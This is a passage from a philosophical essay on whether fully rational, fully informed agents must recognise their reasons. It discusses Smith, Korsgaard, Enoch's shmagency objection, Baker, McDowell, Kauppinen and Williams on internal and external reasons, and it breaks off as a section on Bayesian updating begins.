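Russell objects that Korsgaard has explained only half of what needs explaining. When a consideration fails to move someone, she looks for a psychological cause, such as grief. When it does move them, she thinks their rationality is explanation enough, just as it is when a rational person accepts the conclusion of a sound argument. Russell answers that acting, unlike accepting a conclusion, produces movement and changes the world, and that Humeans can at least point to a desire as the source of that movement. He compares this to asking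 about fire, where damp may explain why something failed to catch, but one can still ask how flames make anything burn.

He is right that "she did it because she was rational" explains little. But Humeans have a similar problem. The creature that works out the means to its ends but never takes them also has desires, so a desire for the end doesn't fully explain why the rest of us take the means.

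### What a fully rational self would want

Michael Smith tried to supply the missing content in *The Moral Problem* (1994). On his account, what a person has reason to do is what she would want her actual self to do if she were fully rational. The fully rational self is an adviser, not an example to copy. For instance, a man who can't stop at one glass has a reason to stay out of the wine cellar. His fully rational self has perfect self-control and could go in safely, but would want the actual man to stay out.

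Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, collects Smith's conditions for full rationality:

1. The agent has no false beliefs.
2. She has all the relevant true beliefs.
3. She deliberates correctly, in the broad sense that Williams gave to deliberation.
4. She is free of depression, apathy and other debilitating states.
5. She seeks a set of desires that is coherent and justified as a whole.

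Smith took the first three from Williams and added the others. He needed the search for justification because it is the part of the procedure that might change what someone wants for its own sake. When people revise their moral beliefs, they often adjust their judgements about cases and their general principles until the two fit. Smith thought we can treat desires in the same way, and can criticise them when they are not suitably general or do not cohere.

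Suppose a man wants his daughter, his nephew and a boy he met on holiday to be well fed. A desire that children in general be well fed would make sense of these three otherwise unrelated desires, which gives him a rational ground for acquiring it. Once he has it, he wants children to be fed for its own sake, not as a means to feeding his daughter. He may also lose his indifference to the children in the next town when he finds that it fits with nothing else he cares about. If rational deliberation works this way, it can give an agent a new final goal.

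Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, denies that rational deliberation has to include this search for a system. Even if it does, the man could instead make his desires more systematic by ceasing to care about anyone except his daughter. He would then have fewer desires, but they would apparently be no less coherent. Street's Caligula already has a single, perfectly general aim, so he has no need to make his desires more systematic. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, accepts that people can want very different things even when their desires are general, coherent and unified.

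### Would all fully rational agents converge?

To solve this problem, Smith added a requirement in 1994: for a desire not to be arbitrary, everyone whose beliefs and desires were otherwise beyond criticism must be such that they would come to share it. He claimed that there are normative reasons only if this convergence would happen, and that we have grounds for some confidence that it would. If he was right about both, a fully rational agent would know what her fully rational self wants, because she would already want it. Recognition and Motivation would both hold for her, whatever she cared about at the start.

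Sobel argues that Smith justified neither claim. He points out that the theory is interesting because it describes a procedure without building in the approved results. If people counted as having deliberated properly only once they wanted the right things, convergence would be certain but trivial. But a procedure that is neutral about results contains nothing that would make people with different desires end up with the same ones.

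Tastes are the easiest example, since nobody expects perfect deliberation to make everyone prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Smith agrees, and treats tastes as part of an agent's circumstances. He prefers beer, so the good wine at his local wine bar gives him no reason to go there, but he accepts that it would if he preferred wine. Fully rational people could therefore all want to have wine *if they like wine*, though only some of them like it. Sobel regards this as a success, because handling tastes well was one of the clearest advantages of the Humean view.

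The same treatment doesn't work for what Allan Gibbard calls ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it. He also wants not to be cruel, even in a situation where he would like to be cruel. Sobel argues that full convergence would require rational agents to agree about which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then to share the same ideals. This requirement extends well beyond moral ideals. Some people want to dress fashionably even in a situation where they no longer cared about it, without thinking that anyone who differs is irrational. Full rationality would have to eliminate such personal ideals, or the people who hold them would have to be wrong to think them optional.

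Smith also claimed that without convergence there would be no reasons at all. He argued that people who disagree about reasons must be talking about the same thing, which they would not be if each meant only "a reason relative to me". Sobel replies that two Humeans can disagree about what a third person has reason to do, because there is a fact about how that person would be motivated after proper deliberation, just as there is a fact about what red wine does to the body.

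Smith also argued that desires which happen to vary from person to person are arbitrary, and that arbitrariness tends to undermine a consideration's normative significance. Humeans deny the second claim. Sobel's preference for chocolate ice cream is arbitrary in this sense, since he could be rational without it, but it still gives him a reason to choose chocolate. He sees nothing incoherent in all reasons being like that.

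Requiring everyone to agree also makes Smith's theory fragile. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal*, which defends Gilbert Harman's objection about a successful criminal, points out that Smith's condition seems to demand unanimity. On Williams's theory, a bank robber with unusual enough desires has no reason to stop, but this doesn't affect anyone else's reasons. On Smith's theory, if even one such robber were fully rational, nobody would have the reason to refrain from robbery that Smith hoped to show everyone has.

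Smith was optimistic that people would agree about right and wrong under better conditions of reflection and discussion, but he did not claim to have proved that they would converge. Even if they did agree, this would be weak evidence about agents with quite different starting points, because people share a biology, a need for company and a long childhood spent depending on others. Thirty years after the book, Smith still explains what is desirable by what we would desire if our desires were beyond criticism, but he thinks the route he took to this theory "leads to a dead end".

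### What an ideal agent must want

Smith's new argument starts from what an agent is. It relies on the argument from which he derived a reason to avoid agony, that an ideal agent must want to protect its capacities to know the world and to realise its desires. In *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, Baker discusses Smith's 2013 version, which adds that these capacities must be *robust*. An ideal agent would exercise both well in a wide range of circumstances, including those in which they conflict. For example, a father who wants to believe that his son is innocent could satisfy this desire by ignoring the evidence. Smith compares pairs of agents that are otherwise ideal, and argues that the one that also has an intrinsic desire to protect and promote these capacities is more secure in its rationality. Elsewhere he extends this desire to everyone's capacities. Since what anyone has reason to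 do is what her ideal counterpart would want her to do, everyone would then have reasons to help others exercise their rational capacities, and not to interfere with them.

This argument is meant to derive particular final goals from the nature of agency. If it works, every ideal agent has those goals whatever else it wants, so we don't have to assume that very different agents will end up agreeing.

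Smith's comparison between the two agents is hard to assess. Almost any agent with long-term plans will want accurate beliefs as a means, because mistakes get in the way. Smith needs the agent to want them as an end, and the difference matters only when a mistake would be useful. Suppose a salesman would sell far more if he believed in a product that he knows to be worthless. A pill that made him believe in it would increase his sales but leave him knowing less. Smith can say that a salesman with a dominant desire to protect his own judgement would face no such conflict. But neither would a salesman who had never wanted sales so badly, so it isn't clear why coherence should require adding a desire if removing one would also avoid the conflict.

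A defender might justify the extension to other people by arguing that an agent already has to rely on its own future self, as when someone begins a long calculation on Monday and finishes it on Friday. On this view, other people are further thinkers the agent may have to rely on. People do depend on one another for most of what they know. But a person's later self usually carries on with her projects, whereas a rival may try to wreck them, and a thief's plans can depend on the night watchman not thinking clearly.

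A deeper difficulty is explaining why anyone should care what an ideal agent wants, and Smith's own work provides the basis for this objection. Discussing Judith Jarvis Thomson's view that things are good by the standards of their kind, Smith observed that lying to the security guard might be a good next move for a burglar. It doesn't follow that the burglar, or anyone else, has a reason to want him to do it. Smith's ideal agent is also ideal by the standards of its kind, so he has to explain why being a good agent gives anyone reasons if being a good burglar doesn't.

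Smith's 2024 answer is that agents have a special place in the basic structure of the world. He defends this with an argument modelled on Descartes. Someone wonders whether she can know anything by reflection alone, thinks about it, and discovers that she exists. To find this out, she acted on a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, so she also knows that she is an agent in a world of causes and effects. Smith concludes that either we have no contentful thoughts or we are agents subject to moral requirements.

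The argument gives her good grounds for thinking that she is an agent. But the moral requirements come from the claim about what ideal agents want, and discovering that she is an agent does not support that claim. She could complete every step of the reflection and still care only about her own curiosity.

### Agents and shmagents

Smith's later argument is a form of *constitutivism*. In *Shmagency revisited*, Enoch (2011) describes constitutivist views as attempts to ground normativity in what is constitutive of action and agency. Something is constitutive of an activity if nothing would count as that activity without it. Chess is the usual comparison, since someone who ignores its rules is playing a different game. Korsgaard, whose work has done much to popularise the view, now thinks of acting as a way of making oneself into a unified agent. On her view, anyone trying to be an agent is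 already trying to follow the principles of practical reason that make this possible.

In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) argued that even if she is right about what agency involves, this would not give the principles any authority. He imagined a *shmagent*, a being much like an agent that lacks whatever constitutivists consider essential to agency. If a philosopher tells it that its movements don't count as actions, it can reply that it doesn't mind how they are classified and ask why it should care about being an agent. Similarly, explaining what chess is doesn't answer a player who asks why she should play it rather than "shmess", a game with slightly different rules.

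The main reply is that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable, because choosing not to act is itself an act. Enoch's story also seems to require the shmagent to ask its question from outside agency, which it cannot do, because asking for a reason to be an agent already uses an agent's capacities. *The Shmagency Question (2015)* argues that philosophers have considerably overestimated the objection, but notes that only some constitutivists base the authority of their norms on this inescapability.

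Inescapability alone does seem a weak basis for authority. A prisoner whose guards force him to play chess every day can't escape the game, but this doesn't give him a reason to care about winning. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* replies more convincingly that agency could ground authoritative reasons for agents even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. Similarly, a woman can have duties as a parent without having had a duty to become one.

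But a constitutivist who answers the shmagent must still decide how much agency requires. If every agent already satisfies a norm, then the bank robber does too, and the norm can't require him to stop. If the norm describes agents at their best, he can fall short of it and still be an agent, as a poor chess player still plays chess. He may then ask why he should try to be a better agent. Pointing out that he can't avoid being an agent doesn't answer him, because he can evidently be one without being a good one.

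### Could an ideal agent deliberate?

These difficulties concern what an ideal agent would want, but Baker argues that no such agent could exist if "ideal" means perfectly rational and omniscient. He is arguing against theories, such as Smith's, that explain all practical reasons by what this agent would do or advise.

Such theories require the agent to know everything. Limiting it to the relevant facts would be circular, because the relevant facts are those that bear on what to do, and the theories are meant to explain which facts those are. But an omniscient agent also knows its own future actions. The final form of Baker's argument has three premises.

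1. If an agent is certain that it will do something, and this certainty doesn't come from its own deliberation, it can't rationally deliberate about whether to do it.
2. A perfectly rational agent must be able to deliberate about something.
3. An omniscient agent is certain in this way about everything it will do.

It follows that no agent is both perfectly rational and omniscient. The clause about the source of the certainty matters because a woman who has decided to mow the lawn may know for that reason that she will mow it, and this knowledge doesn't prevent her from deliberating. But an omniscient woman also knows the state of her brain and the laws that govern it, and she can deduce from them that she will mow the lawn. Asking herself whether to mow it would then seem pointless.

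An obvious objection is that this confuses what *will* happen with what *must*. Someone may know that her husband will order coffee although he is free to order tea. Baker answers that an omniscient and perfectly rational agent must do whatever she will do. Let p be the statement that she performs a certain action, and let □p mean that p is true in every outcome that is still in her power to bring about. She is certain of p, and certain that if she performs the action she will have decided to, and she can't give up either belief at will. Deciding on an alternative while holding both beliefs would be incoherent, and a perfectly rational agent can't be incoherent. So it isn't in her power to decide on an alternative. Only luck could bring one about, and since p is true, luck won't. Therefore p → □p, which is how a fatalist reasons.

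A defender of ideal agents might deny the second premise by arguing that an agent whose desires were already perfect would not need to deliberate. Baker replies that the defender must then explain what makes those desires perfect. If they only have to fit means to ends, the theory does not need an ideal agent, because the actual agent's desires and the truth about how to satisfy them would settle what the actual agent has reason to do. If they have to survive critical reflection, the ideal agent must be able to reflect on whether to be moved by them, which is a kind of deliberation. Smith's later theory is in a similar position, because it requires whatever makes rationality more secure, and a capacity to catch one's own mistakes would surely do that.

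Another suggestion is that the agent could set aside what it knows about its future while deciding. People often do this sensibly. A teacher marking essays ignores what she knows about her students' taste in music because it might bias her. But she can tell that their taste is irrelevant because there is already a fact about which essays are good. On an ideal-agent theory, there is no prior fact about the right choice. Baker compares the agent to an archer who aims into the wind, which makes sense only if the target's position doesn't depend on where a perfectly straight shot would land.

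The most natural fallback is an agent that is *almost* perfect. It could be ignorant of its own future, be unable to deliberate, or deliberate in spite of what it knows. These three agents might give conflicting advice, and Baker sees no principled way to choose between them. An agent that didn't know what it would do would also have to be ignorant of the facts about its brain and character that imply it, or fail to draw an obvious conclusion from them, so ignorance is a more serious defect than it may seem.

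Baker's argument is a serious problem for anyone who *defines* reasons by the choices of an omniscient agent, but it doesn't refute Recognition. Full information, as the opening section defined it, covers only the relevant facts. A rationalist who thinks that reasons exist independently of any ideal agent can say, without circularity, that the agent's own future choices are usually irrelevant. The argument is also about deciding what to do, which is different from seeing what counts in favour of doing it. An omniscient man who already knew that he would book the Tuesday operation might have nothing left to decide, but he could still see that the pain counted against it.

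### What the guarantee costs

A rationalist can make Recognition more secure by including more in full rationality, but each addition makes it easier for a capable agent to fall short of being fully rational. Korsgaard stresses that people aren't always rational even by ordinary standards. Smith sets a higher standard and says that someone can be open to reasoned criticism without being what most people would call irrational. His later ideal is even more demanding, since it includes wanting everyone to be able to think clearly and pursue their own aims.

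A con man might read people superbly, weigh evidence well, plan years ahead and keep his aims in order. He might also not care about his victims' ability to think clearly, and prefer that they didn't. On Smith's later account he isn't fully rational, so his failure to see any reason to stop is no counterexample to the guarantee. But he lacks a desire that none of his schemes depend on, and the account gives no grounds to expect that more evidence or more careful planning would produce it.

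A rationalist could instead set a lower standard for full rationality. If it requires only true beliefs, good planning and consistent aims, the con man could meet it, and nothing would guarantee that he sees a reason to stop. To keep the guarantee and apply it to people like him, a rationalist would have to show that nobody could become so capable without acquiring the further desires. Smith's argument doesn't show this, because it compares an ideal agent with one slightly less secure in its rationality, and someone can fall far short of that ideal and still outwit nearly everyone he meets.

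## The view that recognising reasons is a fallible ability

Humeans can say that the con man has no reason to stop, and rationalists can say that he is not fully rational. Another possibility is that he has a reason to stop but can't recognise it, even though his reasoning is faultless. The philosopher John McDowell allowed for this kind of explanation in *Might there be external reasons?* (1995), his reply to Williams.

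McDowell started from the fact that ethical considerations don't move some people. He granted Williams that someone who comes to believe he has an external reason must gain a new motivation by getting the matter right. But he denied that the person must gain it by deliberating correctly from what he already cared about. Cadilha (2019), in *An Unrealistic Account of Moral Reasons*, quotes McDowell's description of the change as "a transition to deliberating correctly, not one effected by deliberating correctly". The person starts to reason well about the matter only after the change, so his reasoning can't have produced it.

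Cadilha's example is a wallet that a passer-by has dropped. Someone who picks it up may know whose it is, how much the owner will miss it and how easy it would be to run after her, and still see nothing in these facts that favours giving it back. McDowell follows Aristotle in thinking that a decent upbringing teaches people to see such reasons, and he calls the habits of thought and feeling they acquire this way *second nature*. On his view, the finder has a reason to return the wallet even without seeing it. An adult who never had such an upbringing might need "something like a conversion" to see it.

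Faulkner (2019), in *The Nature and Rationality of Conversion*, explains that reasoning can't replace a conversion because the convert ends up making judgements that he could neither have seen to be true nor have reasoned his way to beforehand. One of Faulkner's examples comes from *The Brothers Karamazov*. An army officer regularly lends official money to a merchant, Trifonov, who trades with it at a fair and repays it with interest and a present. When Trifonov learns that the officer is about to lose his command, he keeps the last 4,500 roubles and denies ever having received any money. Suppose the officer had trusted him as a friend. Trifonov knows all about the loan and may well understand what friendship is, but he fails to see that having borrowed the money is a reason to return it. He couldn't work this out from his own interests, since the officer is no longer any use to him.

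McDowell can therefore accept that deliberation produces new motivations only from old ones. If people can also come to see reasons in another way, they may still have reasons that deliberation couldn't lead them to. Williams can't easily treat conversion as a kind of deliberation, although he thought there was no fixed boundary between the two. If every conversion counted as sound deliberation, Trifonov's reason to repay the loan would pass Williams's own test, and so would Owen Wingrave's reason to enlist if some sermon could convert him.

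McDowell faces his own difficulty, because people also convert to cruel or foolish outlooks. Suppose that Trifonov came to value friendship and Owen fell for his family's rhetoric. On McDowell's view, the difference would be that Trifonov now saw matters correctly and Owen did not. Cadilha objects that this provides no independent criterion of correctness. McDowell agrees that there isn't one, since we can examine our ethical outlook only from within it. We can then reasonably ask whether anyone should trust the ability to recognise reasons, but people could have this ability without an independent way to check it.

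### Three models of the ability

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, compares the ability to recognise reasons to perception. A kind person reliably notices when a situation requires kindness. She acts for the reason that the situation requires it, unlike a lioness defending her cubs by blind instinct. She isn't following a rule either. Sparing people's feelings is usually kind, but sometimes somebody's right matters more, and she has to be able to tell when. McDowell thinks no set of principles could settle all such cases in advance, and that mechanically applying even the most carefully written code would eventually give an answer that struck her as wrong. If he is right, someone without this sensitivity couldn't make up for it by learning the principles and the facts and deducing what to do.

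Parfit and the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon think that recognising a reason is more like understanding something than perceiving it. They treat the idea of a reason as basic, and believe that someone who reflects clearly on what agony is can simply understand that it counts against an option. This person understands a general truth, whereas McDowell's kind person sees what a particular situation requires.

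In *Normativity*, Parfit discusses the philosopher R. M. Hare, who he believes lacked some of this understanding. Hare had a young Swiss guest who read a book by Camus and concluded in despair that nothing matters. Hare persuaded him that saying something matters only expresses somebody's concern about it. The guest was concerned about several things, so he recovered. Parfit comments that Hare does not understand a use of the word "matters". On Parfit's view, suffering matters in this sense, and saying so does more than express concern.

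Hare was a distinguished moral philosopher, so if Parfit is right, neither intelligence nor a lifetime of reflection guarantees this understanding. Hare thought there was nothing to understand, and the anecdote can't show which of them was right. The anecdote also concerns the idea of a reason rather than sensitivity to particular reasons. Someone with Hare's view could care about suffering and take full account of it, and an observer might never notice that he was missing anything.

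Kurt Sylvan's *What Apparent Reasons Appear To Be* (2015) describes the ability as a fallible competence. Someone competent with a kind of consideration treats it as a reason only where it is one, at least in favourable conditions. She doesn't need the concept of a reason to do this. In Sylvan's example, a cat may treat its owners like vending machines without knowing what a vending machine is. Similarly, young children can respond sensibly to reasons before they can think about reasons as such. On this model, Hare could be perfectly competent at treating suffering as a reason, whatever he thought about the word "matters".

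### Anna, Beate and Cecile

Antti Kauppinen, in *Rationality as the Rule of Reason*, uses three examples to develop the competence model into a theory of rationality.

- Anna knows that an operation today would be mildly painful for five minutes, and that one tomorrow would be mildly painful for seven. She believes that she has most reason to have it today, but she intends to have it tomorrow.
- Beate intends to buy new shoes today and believes that she must leave right now to do so. She doesn't intend to leave.
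- Cecile, a counterpart of Parfit's Tuesday man, can have five minutes of mild pain today or an hour of agony tomorrow, which is a Tuesday. She believes that she has no reason to avoid pain on future Tuesdays, so she thinks she ought to choose tomorrow, and she intends to. None of her other attitudes conflicts with this, though she knows that when tomorrow comes she will wish she had chosen today.

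Kauppinen thinks that all three women are open to rational criticism, and he wants a single explanation of why. He begins with an idea he finds in Scanlon and Niko Kolodny, that being rational means following one's own view of one's reasons. On this account, rationality requires someone to have an attitude exactly when she thinks she has conclusive reason for it. This explains why Anna is open to criticism, since she goes against her own view.

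Beate is harder to explain because she may not have a view about her reasons. John Broome objects that people rarely have beliefs about their reasons, and that someone who fails to intend the means to her end is irrational with or without them. Kauppinen answers that intending an end already involves treating the means as something there is reason to do. Suppose a man on a diet gives in and decides to have ice cream. He knew all along that he would have to open the freezer to get it, but this strikes him as a reason to open it only now that he has decided. He counts as treating the need to open the freezer as a reason if he would defend his action by citing it, or would be puzzled by someone who wanted ice cream but made no move to get it, even if he never puts the thought into words.

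If this is right, Beate's mistake is the same as Anna's. The argument is easiest to follow if leaving now is both necessary and sufficient for getting the shoes:

1. Beate intends to buy the shoes and believes that she will do so if, and only if, she leaves now.
2. In intending to buy them, she takes this fact to be a conclusive reason to leave.
3. Anyone who takes herself to have conclusive reason to do something, and thinks that doing it is up to her, also takes herself to have conclusive reason to intend to do it.
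4. So Beate takes herself to have conclusive reason to intend to leave.
5. She doesn't intend to leave, so she is going against her own view of her reasons.

She could correct this by setting off or by giving up on the shoes. The second step is doubtful. Even with his hand on the freezer door, the dieter may think that he really shouldn't open it. Kauppinen has to say that this thought doesn't fully express the dieter's view of his reasons, because he has already decided what he is going to do.

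Even if the argument succeeds for Beate, the account fails for Cecile. She lives up to her own view of her reasons perfectly, so on this account she is rational, although her choice is much more foolish than Anna's. Kauppinen adds that when we call someone irrational, we are sometimes objecting to her standard itself, not just to her failure to meet it.

### Knowing a fact without seeing it as a reason

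Parfit's account of rationality does imply that Cecile is at fault. He holds that rationality requires people to respond to their *apparent reasons*. Someone has an apparent reason if she has a non-normative belief whose truth would give her a reason. The hotel guest who wrongly thought the building was on fire had an apparent reason to jump, but no real one. Cecile correctly believes that Tuesday's operation would mean an hour of agony. This gives her a decisive reason to choose today, so rationality requires her to choose today whatever she thinks about her reasons.

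Kauppinen objects that an "apparent reason" in Parfit's sense need not appear to the agent to be a reason. He uses a case of Broome's in which a man knows that the chicken on his plate has salmonella but doesn't recognise this as a reason not to eat it. Kauppinen suggests that a trusted friend may have convinced the man, as a prank, that salmonella is a delicious Italian fish sauce. Parfit's definition implies that the man has an apparent reason not to eat the chicken, and is therefore irrational if he intends to eat it. Broome denies that the man is irrational, and it is hard to disagree.

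Parfit could reply that the man lacks a further non-normative belief, that salmonella makes people ill, and that he would have an apparent reason only if he believed this too. Sylvan argues that adding such beliefs won't solve the general problem, because someone could know *all* the relevant descriptive facts and still be unable to tell what some of them favour. Our competence with reasons has limits, and Sylvan thinks it may not be rational for us to treat a reason as one when it lies beyond those limits.

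A fully informed agent would know what salmonella is, so the prank doesn't show that such an agent could rationally miss a reason. Showing that requires a case where someone is misled about reasons rather than about ordinary facts. Suppose a young woman knows how lonely her grandfather is and how much her visits mean to him. A teacher whose moral judgement has always seemed excellent tells her that this is no reason to visit, and she believes him. She hasn't made a mistake about any ordinary fact. Her belief is less clearly rational than the one in the salmonella case, but Kauppinen thinks people can have misleading evidence about what their evidence supports, and that it can be rational to follow such evidence. If that is true of her, she is rational but misses a reason, and more non-normative information might not reveal it to her.

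Errol Lord avoids the salmonella problem by holding that rationality requires people to respond correctly only to the reasons they *possess*. As Kauppinen describes this view, someone possesses a reason only if she knows the relevant fact and treats it as a reason. The man with the chicken doesn't meet this condition, so he isn't irrational. Kauppinen's counterexample is Della, who has promised to return Larry's book tonight and thinks the promise settles the matter. Unknown to her, she can't return the book, so she has no conclusive reason to do so and can't possess one. But if she failed to form the intention to return it, she would seem to be at fault in much the same way as Anna. Kauppinen says Lord's view at least explains what is wrong with Cecile, but this is doubtful on the definition Kauppinen gives, because Cecile doesn't treat Tuesday's agony as a reason and so doesn't possess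 that reason.

### Competent views about reasons

Kauppinen's solution is that rationality requires an attitude if and only if the agent competently takes herself to have conclusive reason for it. He adds that if she has taken a stance on her reasons for an attitude, rationality permits it only if she competently takes herself to have sufficient reason for it. He calls the whole set of these competences "Reason", so on his view rationality is the rule of Reason.

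Cecile is irrational on this account because her view that she should choose Tuesday is not competent, since she has missed a strong and obvious reason. The man with the chicken relied on a trusted friend, so his mistaken view can still be competent. If he had decided without good grounds that salmonella was good for him, he would be irrational too. A promise is normally a strong reason, and Della knows of nothing that cancels this one. Rationality therefore requires her to intend to return the book, even though she has no conclusive reason to.

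Competence also involves judging how strong reasons are and how they depend on one another. Jumping off a roof would be briefly exhilarating, which is a reason to jump, though a very weak one compared with the likelihood of a broken leg. Someone's reason to catch the train to Oxford depends on her reason to be in Oxford, so she loses the first if she loses the second. A person can be good at such judgements in one area of life and bad at them in another.

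If rationality depends on getting reasons right, someone who is deceived through bad luck may seem irrational. Kauppinen imagines two women, Norma and Enya, who have had the same experiences, except that Enya's are illusions created by an evil demon. Most philosophers would say that they are equally rational, but Enya is constantly wrong about what she has reason to do. She might set off for a party, expecting it to be fun, when there is no party. Kauppinen answers that Enya is wrong about the party but right that something's being fun is a reason to do it. That is a *basic* reason, and he thinks truths about basic reasons hold in every possible world, including Enya's. Enya is competent if she gets these truths right and combines them sensibly with how things appear to her.

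Unlike Enya, an agent that knows all the relevant facts can miss a reason only by failing to see that some basic consideration counts, or failing to work out how it applies to those facts. Competence makes such failures less likely but doesn't rule them out. Kauppinen also suggests that rationality may require only *minimal* competence, enough to recognise the most obvious reasons and weigh them adequately. Someone who compares several holidays and chooses a slightly worse one has not been irrational. On this view, a rational and fully informed agent can therefore miss a reason, at least if the reason isn't obvious, so Recognition is false.

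The theory doesn't specify which dispositions are competent. Kauppinen leaves this to substantive theories of what we have reason to do, and says that a tendency to count future agony against an action is *presumably* one of them. Street could reply that Cecile's indifference fits her own values, and that calling it incompetent assumes what the Humean denies. Kauppinen's account explains why Cecile is irrational if the agony gives her a reason to choose today, but it can't be used to prove that the agony gives her that reason.

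### How the ability can fail

A person may fail to see a reason because of her history, her present condition or her circumstances.

- Some people never acquire the ability. A boy whose parents taught him to pick pockets may grow up to see a dropped wallet as a stroke of luck and nothing more.
- Illness, injury or exhaustion can damage it. A nurse who once saw at once that a patient's fear was a reason to slow down may, after years on an overstretched ward, still notice the fear but no longer think it bears on what she should do.
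- Circumstances can mislead someone whose ability is intact. The granddaughter who trusted her teacher is an example. A strong desire can have a similar effect. McDowell, following Aristotle, thinks it can cloud a person's appreciation of what a situation requires, as when a man who badly wants another drink only half takes in why he should go home to his sick child.

More facts about the wallet's owner or the patient wouldn't necessarily help the boy or the nurse, who may already know all the facts that matter. The nurse may need a long rest, whereas the boy needs something closer to a second upbringing. It can also be hard for an observer to tell whether the ability to recognise reasons has failed, because the nurse might still see that her patient's fear is a reason to slow down but be too tired to be moved by it.

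### Irrational or merely wrong?

Philosophers who think that recognising reasons is an ability disagree about whether someone who lacks it is irrational. Parfit holds that having irrational beliefs about practical reasons makes a person practically irrational in one way, and Kauppinen agrees with him about Cecile. They say we can't call Anna irrational, in the ordinary sense of the word, and deny that Cecile is.

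Scanlon uses "irrational" more narrowly. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he wrote that the clearest kind of irrationality occurs when a person's attitudes "fail to conform to his or her own judgments". Anna is irrational by this standard, but Cecile may just be wrong. Similarly, on McDowell's view, if no process of reasoning would have shown Trifonov that he had a reason to repay the loan, we can't call him irrational for failing to see it.

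Part of this disagreement is verbal. In Fogal and Worsnip's terms, Scanlon's clearest cases of irrationality are structural, while Parfit also counts substantive faults as irrational. Scanlon and Parfit could agree about everything Cecile thinks and does, and about her reasons, and still disagree about whether to call her irrational.

The meaning of "rational" affects what full rationality guarantees. On Scanlon's narrow use, an agent could be perfectly rational, know every non-normative fact and still fail to recognise many of its reasons. On Parfit's wider use, this agent would not be fully rational. Full rationality and full information are then more likely to guarantee that an agent recognises its reasons, but only because rationality now includes the ability to recognise them.

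The wider use also makes it harder to distinguish cruelty from irrationality. People who ignore their own future agony seem irrational, but people who ignore the agony of others seem cruel, and we don't usually call them irrational as well. Kauppinen can preserve this distinction if cruel people miss only reasons that are not obvious, since they may then be minimally competent. But the reason not to torture someone seems about as obvious as any. He acknowledges that his proposal may not satisfy Williams and Scanlon, who both insist on the distinction.

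### Are external reasons bluff?

Williams's charge of bluff concerns this accusation of irrationality. In *Internal and external reasons*, he argued that people who make the accusation need to say precisely what it amounts to, because they want any rational agent to have to acknowledge the reason. If they can't point to a fault in a cruel man's deliberation, they may only mean that things would be better if he acted differently.

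Williams raised a further difficulty about the Wingraves. A philosopher who believes in external reasons will probably think that the family is wrong and that Owen has no reason to join the army. This philosopher would have to say that he and the Wingraves mean the same thing by "reason". But Williams thought the family almost certainly didn't mean that rational deliberation would lead Owen to enlist.

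McDowell replies best if he accuses no one of irrationality. He can agree with Williams that the trouble with an egoistic person is not characteristically irrationality. Saying that Trifonov has a reason to repay the loan means that his having borrowed the money counts in favour of repaying it, whether or not he can see this. It isn't a prediction about what he would do if he deliberated well. The Wingraves can use "reason" in the same sense and be mistaken, since someone who believes in external reasons doesn't have to accept every claim about them.

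Williams might still ask what this adds to saying that Trifonov is dishonest. It adds that Trifonov is getting something wrong and doesn't merely have a character that other people dislike. But then we need to know what he is getting wrong. Cadilha cites Charles Larmore's complaint that explaining how people learn to see reasons doesn't explain what reasons are. Bakhurst (2022), in *Categorical Moral Requirements*, defends McDowell against a different objection by arguing that ordinary moral reasons are complete without a foundation in pure practical reason. This replies to Kantians, but it won't satisfy a Humean who doubts that external reasons exist.

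Parfit and Kauppinen can't reply in McDowell's way, because they do call Cecile irrational, so Kauppinen has to explain what kind of criticism this is. He compares it with our attitude to Erika, who steals a T-shirt because she fancies it. Unknown to her, the manufacturer is seriously abusing its workers, and stealing its products is the only way to put it out of business. She does what she ought to do, but we still think less of her, because someone who makes decisions in this way could easily have done wrong. Similarly, to call someone irrational is to say that she has formed an attitude in a way that was likely to go wrong. This gives us reason to trust her less but doesn't imply that she is to blame, since she may lack competence through no fault of her own.

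Kauppinen's explanation makes the charge of irrationality precise, as Williams demanded. But the charge is true of Cecile only if she has a reason to avoid Tuesday's agony, so the explanation gives a Humean no new grounds for accepting that she has one.

### Reasons that an agent cannot see

Philip Pettit and Michael Smith point out another consequence of McDowell's view in *External Reasons* (2006). In a passage Cadilha quotes, they interpret him as saying that people can have reasons they lack "the capacity to recognize and respond to", and would need a conversion to acquire that capacity. This is hard to reconcile with offering reasons to each other, which is one of the main things we do with them. When we tell someone he has a reason, we usually invite him to take it into account, and there is little point in inviting him to do something he can't do. For example, nobody tells a baby that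 her mother's exhaustion is a reason to stop crying. Axel Honneth makes a related objection, which Cadilha also quotes. He says that rational argument won't give moral sensitivity to someone without the right upbringing, just as it won't persuade someone closed to modern music to enjoy twelve-tone works.

A defender of McDowell can answer by distinguishing whether someone has a reason from whether it would be useful or fair to tell him so. An X-ray may be good evidence of a fracture before a medical student has learned to read it. Likewise, Trifonov may have a reason to repay the loan even if telling him so would achieve nothing, and we can accept this without blaming him for being unable to see it. In *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons*, Brunero considers newer arguments for internalism, including some based on our practices of reasoning with others, and concludes that none of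 them gives us sufficient reason to accept it. Trifonov also differs importantly from the baby he is compared with, since he weighs considerations whenever he makes a deal and she can't yet weigh them at all.

But the X-ray analogy is convincing partly because the student can learn to read X-rays. People can sometimes change their ethical outlook just as deeply. Faulkner describes Plenty Coups, the last great chief of the Crow nation, who grew up believing that courage meant planting a stick in battle and not retreating from it. This was no longer possible when his people moved to a reservation. Guided by a dream, he came to think that courage could mean listening and learning what the Crow had to do to keep their lands. If no upbringing, experience or conversion could ever enable an agent to see a certain reason, it would be much less clear what we meant by saying the agent had that reason.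 As Williams suspected, we might mean only that things would be better if the agent acted differently.

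## Can good reasoning from complete facts show an agent its reasons?

Someone who can't see a reason might still be able to infer it. Astronomers can't see a star's mass, but they infer it from how its neighbours move. If a flawless reasoner could likewise infer its reasons from the ordinary facts, Recognition would be true. Trifonov would then need more facts and better reasoning rather than a conversion.

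### Updating on the facts

Bayesian reasoning is a widely used formal model of learning from evidence. A Bayesian gives each hypothesis a *credence*, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. When she observes something, she adjusts each credence according to how strongly that hypothesis and its rivals predicted it.

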